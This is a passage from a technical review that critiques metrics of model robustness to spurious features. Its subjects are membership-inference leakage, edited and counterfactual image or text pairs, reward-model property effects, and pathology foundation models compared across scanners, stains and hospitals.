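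The same example counts against using the attack as a measure of stability. By that measure A is the more stable model, although it confidently misclassifies 30% of the new images. The result also depends on the threshold. If we raise it to 1.0, the attacker correctly identifies every training image, but only 30% of A's unseen images and 10% of B's. Attack accuracy is then 65% for A and 55% for B, which makes B the more stable model.

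### What the attack mixes together

The training images in this attack come from the training angles and the others come from 0 and 90 degrees. The attack could therefore succeed because the model has memorised its training images or because its losses depend on the angle. Only the second cause concerns stable features. New images at the training angles would help to separate the two. If the attack can distinguish training images from new ones at the same angles, the model has memorised its training images. If it can distinguish new images at 30 degrees from new images at 90, the model's losses depend on the angle. Mahajan and colleagues set aside 400 images per training angle for validation, but did not use them this way.

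Another of their experiments suggests that memorisation contributed. They trained ERM and Perfect-Match with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. On digits, the noise made ERM much harder to attack but changed little for Perfect-Match. If ERM had leaked only because it relied on the angle, limiting the influence of single images should not have helped so much. But the noise also lowers accuracy, and a less accurate model may have higher losses on its training images for that reason alone.

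The agreement with the mean rank is also weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a few training methods on two sets of images that differ only in what the pictures show. Perfect-Match, which had the best score on both measures, trained on the true pairs. Class collapse, which may explain Random-Match's poor mean rank, may also have made it easy to attack, because the training losses would be unusually low if its penalty pulled together the training images of each class but not images at new angles.

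The slab data provide a better test, because Mahajan and colleagues could measure reliance there by randomising the spurious feature. Methods that relied less on that feature were harder to attack, whether the change of domain was small or large. But the difference between training and test accuracy tracked reliance as well, so on these data the attack added little to this much simpler calculation.

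### Chest X-rays

Mahajan and colleagues also tried the attack on models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used three collections, NIH, CheXpert and RSNA, training on two and testing on the third, with each collection as the test domain in turn. In the training domains, they shifted all the images without pneumonia downwards, so a model could use the position of the lungs as a spurious feature. They didn't shift the images in the test domain.

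With RSNA or NIH as the test domain, the methods that lost more accuracy in the new domain were also easier to attack. On RSNA, Hybrid was the hardest to attack, followed by MatchDG. With CheXpert as the test domain, CSD lost more accuracy than MatchDG but was about equally hard to attack. Mahajan and colleagues speculate that CSD had learned stable features. They had no matched pairs across hospitals, so they had no mean rank to check this against, and they draw no conclusion about stable features from the X-rays.

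They could have checked part of it, because they knew what the spurious feature was. An X-ray and a copy shifted up or down form a matched pair that differs only in position. With such pairs they could have calculated a mean rank for each method, or counted how often the shift changed the diagnosis.

### Later work on leakage

Researchers now measure leakage differently. A threshold on the loss treats every easy image as a training image, since a clearly written 1 has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues use a stronger attack called LiRA, which compares each example with itself. The attacker trains a set of similar models, half of them with the example and half without, and records each one's confidence, log(p/(1 − p)). A normal distribution fitted to each half gives the ratio

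Λ = P(target model's confidence | trained with the example) / P(target model's confidence | trained without it).

For the clearly written 1, the two distributions are almost the same and Λ is close to 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Λ can be large for an odd-looking digit that a model gets right only if the digit was in its training data.

They also report the share of training examples that the attacker identifies while mistaking very few other examples for training data, because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. If an attacker is certain about 1% of the training examples and guesses on everything else, its average accuracy is only about 50.3%, even though the people in that 1% have no protection from the attack.

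Zhang and colleagues used these methods to study ordinary networks on five datasets with known spurious correlations. On Waterbirds and CelebA, examples in the most exposed minority group were about 10 times as vulnerable as those in the least exposed group. On two text datasets, they were about 4 times as vulnerable. Satellite images with 62 classes showed no such difference. When the researchers merged those classes into four, most groups became harder to attack, but one minority group did not. The number of classes therefore also affects leakage, which makes attack results from different tasks hard to compare.

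They then applied training methods that reduce the harm from spurious correlations, such as GroupDRO. Accuracy on the worst groups improved, but leakage did not fall consistently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods do not change the memorisation of individual examples. This is a problem for using leakage as a measure of reliance, since a classifier can improve on the worst group without leaking less. But it does not quite refute Mahajan and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues also found that the robust methods learned essentially the same features as ordinary training. If the features did not change, a measure of stable features should not change either.

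Other work shows that memorisation and spurious features can be hard to separate. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks trained on data in which a few examples carried an added spurious feature. These examples were generally easier to identify as training data when there were fewer of them. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) analyses image backgrounds that have no statistical relation to the label. A model can still memorise the background of a training image and give that image's label when the same background appears behind something else.

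A model that ignores every spurious feature can also leak. Suppose some handwritten 4s are mislabelled, and a network that uses only shape memorises the exact shape of each one. Its loss is low on those images and high on new 4s mislabelled in the same way. The attack would then count against the network's stability, even though the network's predictions depend only on shape.

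## Matched pairs in real data

Most photographs, medical scans and written answers have no matching second version. Researchers can make one by altering the input, or look for data in which someone has already recorded the same object twice. They can make altered pairs for almost any dataset, but these show only how a model responds to the chosen alterations and any accidental damage they cause. Recorded pairs contain the differences that real scanners and laboratories produce, though sometimes the object has also changed between recordings.

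### Altering an image

Blurring or tinting a photograph is an easy way to make a matched pair. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *CI-JEPA*, measure how much such edits change a network's representation of the image. They started from I-JEPA, which trains a network without labels to predict the representation of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Their version is also trained to predict how an edit will change the representation. They applied three edits to images from Flowers102, a collection of 8,189 flower photographs. Covering the centre of the flower removes something that may help to identify it, while blurring or tinting the background should not matter.

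Covering the centre moved the representation by 4.42 on average, tinting the background by 3.48 and blurring it by 2.83. Dutta and colleagues divide the first distance by each of the other two, which gives 1.27 and 1.56, and treat a ratio above 1 as desirable. Tinting may still have a larger effect than covering in some images. The standard deviations were 0.37 for covering and 0.98 for tinting, so if the two distances were unrelated and roughly normally distributed, this would happen in nearly a fifth of the images.

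The ratio also depends on how strong the edits are, as Dutta and colleagues acknowledge. A fainter tint would raise it without any change to the model. The ratio could still be used to compare two models on the same edits, but they did not calculate it for the ordinary I-JEPA network, so we can't tell whether the extra task helped. Their network was slightly more accurate (78.14% against 77.55%), but the difference is only six of the 1,020 validation images.

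Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FACTOR*, use altered copies to correct an object detector while it is in use. The detector, Grounding DINO, finds objects that the user names in text. The method works as follows:

1. Change the brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather of the image, one after another, to make a single altered copy.
2. Run the detector on both images. Pair each region of the original with the region of the copy that overlaps it most, and drop the pair if the overlap is below 0.3 (the shared area divided by the combined area).
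3. For each pair, calculate Σ p log(p/p̃), where p and p̃ are the class probabilities in the original and the copy. This is 0 if they agree exactly.
4. Lower the class scores, with a larger correction where the disagreement is greater.

On COCO-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, this correction raised the smaller detector's average precision from 21.6% to 29.3%. Part of the gain comes from two weights that need no altered copy. They estimate how strongly a region resembles words such as "blur" and how closely those words relate to each class. With these two weights alone, precision was 27.7%.

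Disagreement within a pair can be justified, because blur and noise can hide a small object, and a detector should then be less confident. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute all disagreement to features that should not matter. Since all six changes happen at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one was responsible. The comparison also leaves out objects that the detector no longer finds in the copy, because those regions have no counterpart. The corruptions in COCO-C include brightness, contrast, blur, noise, fog and snow, much like the alterations, so the gain is little evidence about other changes, such as an unusual background.

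### Edits that change more than intended

Some features are harder to change separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises blond hair in celebrity photographs. Some editing methods push an image straight across the classifier's decision boundary, which can change the person's apparent gender along with the hair. If the classifier's answer flips, we don't know which change caused it.

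Bender and colleagues' method represents an image as a combination of many directions, each of which ideally stands for one property. It changes the amount of one direction, and an image generator draws a picture from the new representation. To rank the directions by their effect on a classifier, they count only edits that measurably change the intended property and flip the classifier's answer.

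They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars and found a cue that they describe as new, a central view down a receding railway track, with 40 verified flips. Generated pairs can therefore reveal cues that nobody has listed. But confirming that the intended property changed does not show that everything else stayed the same.

The same problem occurs in text, where a language model that rewrites an answer to be more cheerful may also correct its spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for reward models, which score another model's answers. It aims to measure how much a property, such as length or a positive tone, changes the score R. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the property doesn't isolate its effect, because positive answers may also have fewer typos. Comparing each answer with a rewritten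 version has a similar flaw, because the rewriting also removes typos.

They therefore rewrite twice. If an answer has the property, a language model first removes it and then puts it back, and the estimated effect is

R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once).

If the answer lacks the property, the language model first adds it and then removes it, and the order of subtraction is reversed. The model has rewritten both of the compared texts, so both have corrected spelling.

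Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a property that should not affect the score: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. In these two reviews, the typos affect 30% of the words in the first:

| Review | Original score | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
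| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Typos lower the first review's score by two points, but with one rewrite, the initial vowel appears to cause the drop. Across the dataset, the error of the one-rewrite estimate grew as typos became more frequent, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they measured how length affects a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. Rewriting each review twice again gave an estimated effect near zero at every share. Rewriting once also gave estimates near zero, but they became more negative as the correlation between length and positivity grew.

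On leading reward models, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost them about $60, so the method is affordable.

The estimate is provably correct on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of the property. The first assumption could easily fail for length. If the rewriter adds headings when it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one, their effect on the score will be counted as an effect of length. The second assumption fails if the reward model penalizes typos more in long answers. Rewriting can also fail outright. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative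 again, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size".

The method doesn't transfer directly to the distances used in pair scores. RATE averages positive and negative differences, so random errors cancel, but a distance is never negative. Suppose an edit should leave the representation unchanged but adds a random error with mean b and total variance v, and a second edit replaces that error with a fresh one. The mean squared distance is then |b|² + v between the original and the edited version, and 2v between the two edited versions. Editing twice therefore reduces the distance if the error is mostly consistent (|b|² > v), as with corrected spelling, but increases it if the error is mostly random.

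### The same tissue under different scanners and stains

Some of the best found pairs come from pathology, because the same glass slide can go through several scanners. Pathologists usually stain thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that laboratories apply in different ways. The PLISM dataset covers 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned with seven slide scanners. It has one slide image for every combination of staining method and scanner, 91 in total.

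In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) used PLISM to compare 13 foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images, usually without labels, so that others can reuse their representations. Filiot and colleagues aligned the slides and cut 16,278 small images, or tiles, from the same positions on each. For each pair of slides, they measured the average cosine similarity between matching tiles and the top-10 overlap, which they call top-10 accuracy.

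Their candidate pool contains all 32,555 other tiles from both slides, so random guessing would put the partner in the top ten 0.03% of the time. Because the pool includes tiles from the input's own slide, the score can detect an offset that a scanner adds to all its images. The table gives medians over slide pairs for nine of the models.

| Model | Cosine, scanner changed | Top-10, scanner changed | Top-10, stain changed | Cosine, both changed | Top-10, both changed |
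|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 0.92 | 86% | 32% | 0.79 | 18% |
| CONCH | 0.93 | 75% | 24% | 0.84 | 16% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.85 | 74% | 33% | 0.67 | 17% |
| Virchow2 | 0.88 | 61% | 31% | 0.77 | 16% |
| UNI | 0.76 | 53% | 17% | 0.53 | 5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 50% | 19% | 0.56 | 5% |
| Phikon | 0.81 | 13% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.4% |
| Hibou L16 | 0.65 | 6% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| PLIP | 0.92 | 5% | 4% | 0.87 | 0.4% |

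H0-mini and PLIP have the same cosine similarity when only the scanner changes, but H0-mini places the partner in the top ten 86% of the time, while PLIP does so 5% of the time. PLIP must give nearly all tiles similar representations, like the untrained network of Biscione and Bowers. Filiot and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity alone is not enough. *DistillPath* (2026) nevertheless averages cosine similarity with top-10 overlap for its overall PLISM score, so a high cosine can partly make up for failed retrieval. It also uses 8,139 tiles, half as many as Filiot and colleagues used, which makes the partner easier to find.

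A model that recognised only the type of tissue would rank the partner in the top ten about 1.4% of the time. This estimate assumes that all 46 types have equal numbers of tiles, which would put about 700 tiles of the same type on the two slides. Phikon, Hibou L16 and PLIP score lower than this when scanner and stain both change. It is more likely that they rank tiles from the input's own slide, which share its scanner and stain, ahead of the partner than that they confuse every type of tissue.

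H0-mini is a small model that Filiot and colleagues trained to imitate H-Optimus-0, which has about 13 times as many parameters. H0-mini did much better than the larger model when only the scanner changed, but their scores were within a point of each other whenever the stain changed. Filiot and colleagues work for Owkin and Bioptimus and own stock in these companies, so independent tests would be useful. Results varied widely between slide pairs. UNI2-h had a median top-10 overlap of 50% across scanners, with an interquartile range of 56 percentage points, so its score with one pair of scanners does little to predict its score with another.

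*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examines H-Optimus-0 with SCORPION, another dataset designed to isolate the effect of the scanner. The paper reports mean average precision, a score for inputs that have several partners. To score one input, we go down the ranked list and, at each partner, note the share of items so far that are partners. We then average these shares. If three partners rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. With only one partner, the score equals the reciprocal rank.

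H-Optimus-0 scored 0.91 at its last layer and about 0.99 after further training to make it more robust. Before that training, it matched images well across scanners only in its last few blocks of layers. Afterwards, it matched them equally well about eight blocks earlier. Scoring an earlier layer of the original model would therefore have made it look much less robust.

### Pairs that share only a class

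Few patients have tissue slides at two hospitals. Researchers who want to compare hospitals usually have to settle for images of the same disease from different people. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, do this with a robustness index. For every image, they find the k nearest others by cosine distance and calculate

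R_k = (number of neighbours of the same class) / (number of neighbours from the same medical centre),

with both counts summed over all images. They used k = 50 and 2,000 images of five cancer types from five centres, with ten slides for each available combination and ten images per slide.

Nine of the ten models tested had an index below 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, Phikon 0.84, UNI 0.88 and UNI2-h 0.93. Only Virchow2, at 1.2, had more neighbours of the same cancer type than from the same centre.

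We calculate that the index of an ideal model would be about 4 on these data, although De Jong and colleagues say it would approach infinity. Some centres lack some cancer types, and each type comes from three to five centres. Even if all the neighbours had the right cancer type and the model ignored the centre completely, about a quarter of them would come from the same centre by chance. A model that grouped images only by centre would have an index of about 0.25.

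A representation that held no information would score 1 and beat nine of the ten models, because a random neighbour has the same chance (21%) of sharing the cancer type as of sharing the centre. It helps to report the two counts separately, as with the other scores that an uninformative representation can pass.

Neighbours from the same slide also pull the index towards 1, because they share both the class and the centre and so add equally to both counts. Suppose an image's 50 neighbours include the nine other images from its slide. If 30 of the remaining 41 share its class and ten share its centre, the index is 30/10, or 3.0, without the nine and 39/19, or about 2.1, with them. One could leave out images from the same slide, or count only neighbours that share exactly one of the two attributes.

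De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the centre affects predictions. They used only breast and colon cancer images, because all five centres supplied both. They classified each image by a vote of its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours from a wrong class. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the image's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from that centre. This shows that the nearest-neighbour classifier relies on the centre, but other classifiers built on Phikon-v2 may not.

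*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a larger benchmark that includes the index. According to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, PathoROB combines four datasets with about 100,000 tissue sections, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The article describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy tissue.

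*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the main results. Twenty models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then statistically correcting the representations for the centre did not fully remove the loss of performance across centres. These scores apparently use a different scale from the original index, on which Virchow2 scored above 1.

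*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) adds a score that measures only how tightly images cluster by centre. Lower scores are better, but a representation that mixed up all its images would also score low, so the score makes sense only alongside a measure of how well the model separates the cancers.

In cell imaging, researchers give the same drug to several wells of cells and photograph each one. Mean average precision can measure whether wells with the same drug rank ahead of untreated wells. The wells contain different cells, so they are repeats of a treatment rather than matched pairs like the rotated digits. Wells on one plate also share staining and timing. If all the wells with one drug are on the same plate, a model can find them by recognising the plate.

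The next table shows what each comparison holds constant.

| Comparison | What the two inputs share | Candidates or other baseline |
|---|---|---|
| PLISM, different scanner | The same slice of tissue | 32,555 tiles from both slides |
| PLISM, different stain | Neighbouring slices of the same tissue | 32,555 tiles from both slides |
| Robustness index of de Jong and colleagues | Cancer type only | 1,999 images of all types and centres |
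| Repeated cell experiments | Treatment only | Wells without the treatment |

### What can go wrong with found pairs

Differently stained samples in PLISM come from different slices of tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes the samples as serial sections, which are slices cut one after another from the same block. Neighbouring slices share much of their structure but do not contain exactly the same cells. The drop in H0-mini's top-10 overlap from 86% across scanners to 32% across stains therefore combines the effect of the stain with that of a different slice. Staining two neighbouring slices the same way and scoring that pair as well could separate the two effects.

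Even when both images show the same slice, they may not line up exactly. A small shift can add a strip of neighbouring tissue to one side of the tile and remove a strip from the other. This lowers the score of a model that represents fine detail, even though the error is in the alignment. The problem matters most when the candidates include adjacent tiles, which may look nearly identical to the partner. One could test for it by removing the candidates closest to the true position, or by counting an adjacent tile as correct.

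Removing near-duplicates makes the test easier, so it should be done for all models at once. If the candidates are too different, the test becomes too easy. Pools drawn from a single tissue type would make it harder, like the same-class pools for digits.

The conditions in a dataset may also be unlike those in which a model will be used. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) left out two of PLISM's 13 staining conditions because overnight exposure to haematoxylin makes the colour unrealistically intense. At least one of those two conditions appears in 23 of the 78 possible pairs of stains, so almost 30% of the stain comparisons in PLISM may be harsher than anything a hospital would produce.

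When scans are weeks or months apart, the patient may have changed. A good model should then give the two scans different representations, and perhaps different diagnoses, but the resulting low pair score would count against it. Scoring pairs separately by the time between scans would help, because changes in the patient should lower the score less for scans taken on the same day, while scanner effects should lower it just as much.

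Patients who have been to two hospitals are also unusual. Many may have moved to a specialist because their disease was severe or hard to diagnose, so scores measured on them may not apply to other patients. For patients seen at only one hospital, class-based scores are the main alternative, but they have the same problem as class matching in the two-variable example. If one hospital's breast cancers are more advanced, they will resemble each other for biological reasons, and the robustness index will count that resemblance as an effect of the hospital.

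### Pair scores and accuracy at new hospitals

Filiot and colleagues tested whether H0-mini's better pair scores carried over to predictions about breast cancer. They built simple classifiers on the representations of H0-mini and H-Optimus-0 and applied them to patients from three outside sources: two French cancer centres (IGR and CLB) and an American dataset (CuriMeta). The classifiers predicted receptors on the tumour (ER, PR and HER2) or an inherited mutation in a BRCA gene. For each tumour, they compared predictions from slides stained differently or scanned on different machines. The concordance coefficient in the table is 1 when the two predictions are always identical.

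| Prediction and source | AUC, H0-mini | AUC, H-Optimus-0 | Concordance, H0-mini | Concordance, H-Optimus-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA, CLB | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| BRCA, CuriMeta | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ER, CLB | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ER, IGR | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| ER, CuriMeta | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| PR, CLB | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| PR, IGR | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
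| PR, CuriMeta | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| HER2, IGR | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

H0-mini's predictions were more consistent in eight of the nine cases and equally consistent in the other. Its AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks patients, was clearly higher only for BRCA mutations. In the other seven cases, the models' AUCs were within 0.01 of each other. A better pair score was associated with more consistent predictions but little improvement in accuracy.

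Of the two PLISM scores, cosine similarity fits this result better. When only the stain changed, H0-mini and H-Optimus-0 had almost the same top-10 overlap (32% and 33%), but H0-mini had the higher cosine similarity (0.83 against 0.73). The breast cancer classifiers average the representations of all the tiles on a slide, so they don't need to distinguish one tile from its neighbours. For them, a shift that affects the whole slide probably matters more than the partner's rank. A comparison of only two models can't establish which score is the better predictor.

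Filiot and colleagues also report two other benchmarks that include more models. One involves predicting gene activity from tissue images, and the other mostly involves recognising or outlining structures. For each benchmark, we calculate a rank correlation of about 0.6 between average performance and top-10 overlap across scanners, among the 11 models with results on everything. That may only mean that some models represent tissue better in general, and there were clear exceptions to the correlation. UNI2-h did best at predicting gene activity but was sixth at finding partners across scanners, and Hibou L16 was fifth at predicting gene activity with an overlap of only 6%.

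A model with a low pair score can still support good diagnosis, because a classifier can learn to ignore what varies. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* describes a test of seven models on soft-tissue tumours stained and scanned under controlled conditions. UNI-v2 was among the more robust, although UNI2-h, apparently from the same model family, found only 19% of partners across stains in PLISM. Robustness improved further when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

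*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) finds that robustness and generalisation go together when the models compared are very different. The study compared 12 pathology foundation models with older convolutional networks under 11 artificial changes and on test data chosen to differ from the training data. The foundation models did better on both tests. Medium-sized ones were about as robust as the largest, so the advantage did not simply grow with size.

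Training the same model with and without matched pairs gives a more direct test. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does this for several foundation models, keeping each original network fixed and training a small set of added weights on PLISM's matched tiles. The reported gains in downstream performance suggest that training on the pairs can help a model beyond PLISM. The gains don't show that a model's PLISM score predicts its accuracy elsewhere. For models trained on PLISM, that score is also circular, as the mean rank is for Perfect-Match.

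Filiot and colleagues could test that prediction with the models they already have, because they ran the breast cancer classifiers on only two of their 13 models. Running the classifiers on the other 11 would show whether models with better pair scores are more accurate at new hospitals, and whether cosine similarity or top-10 overlap better predicts that accuracy.
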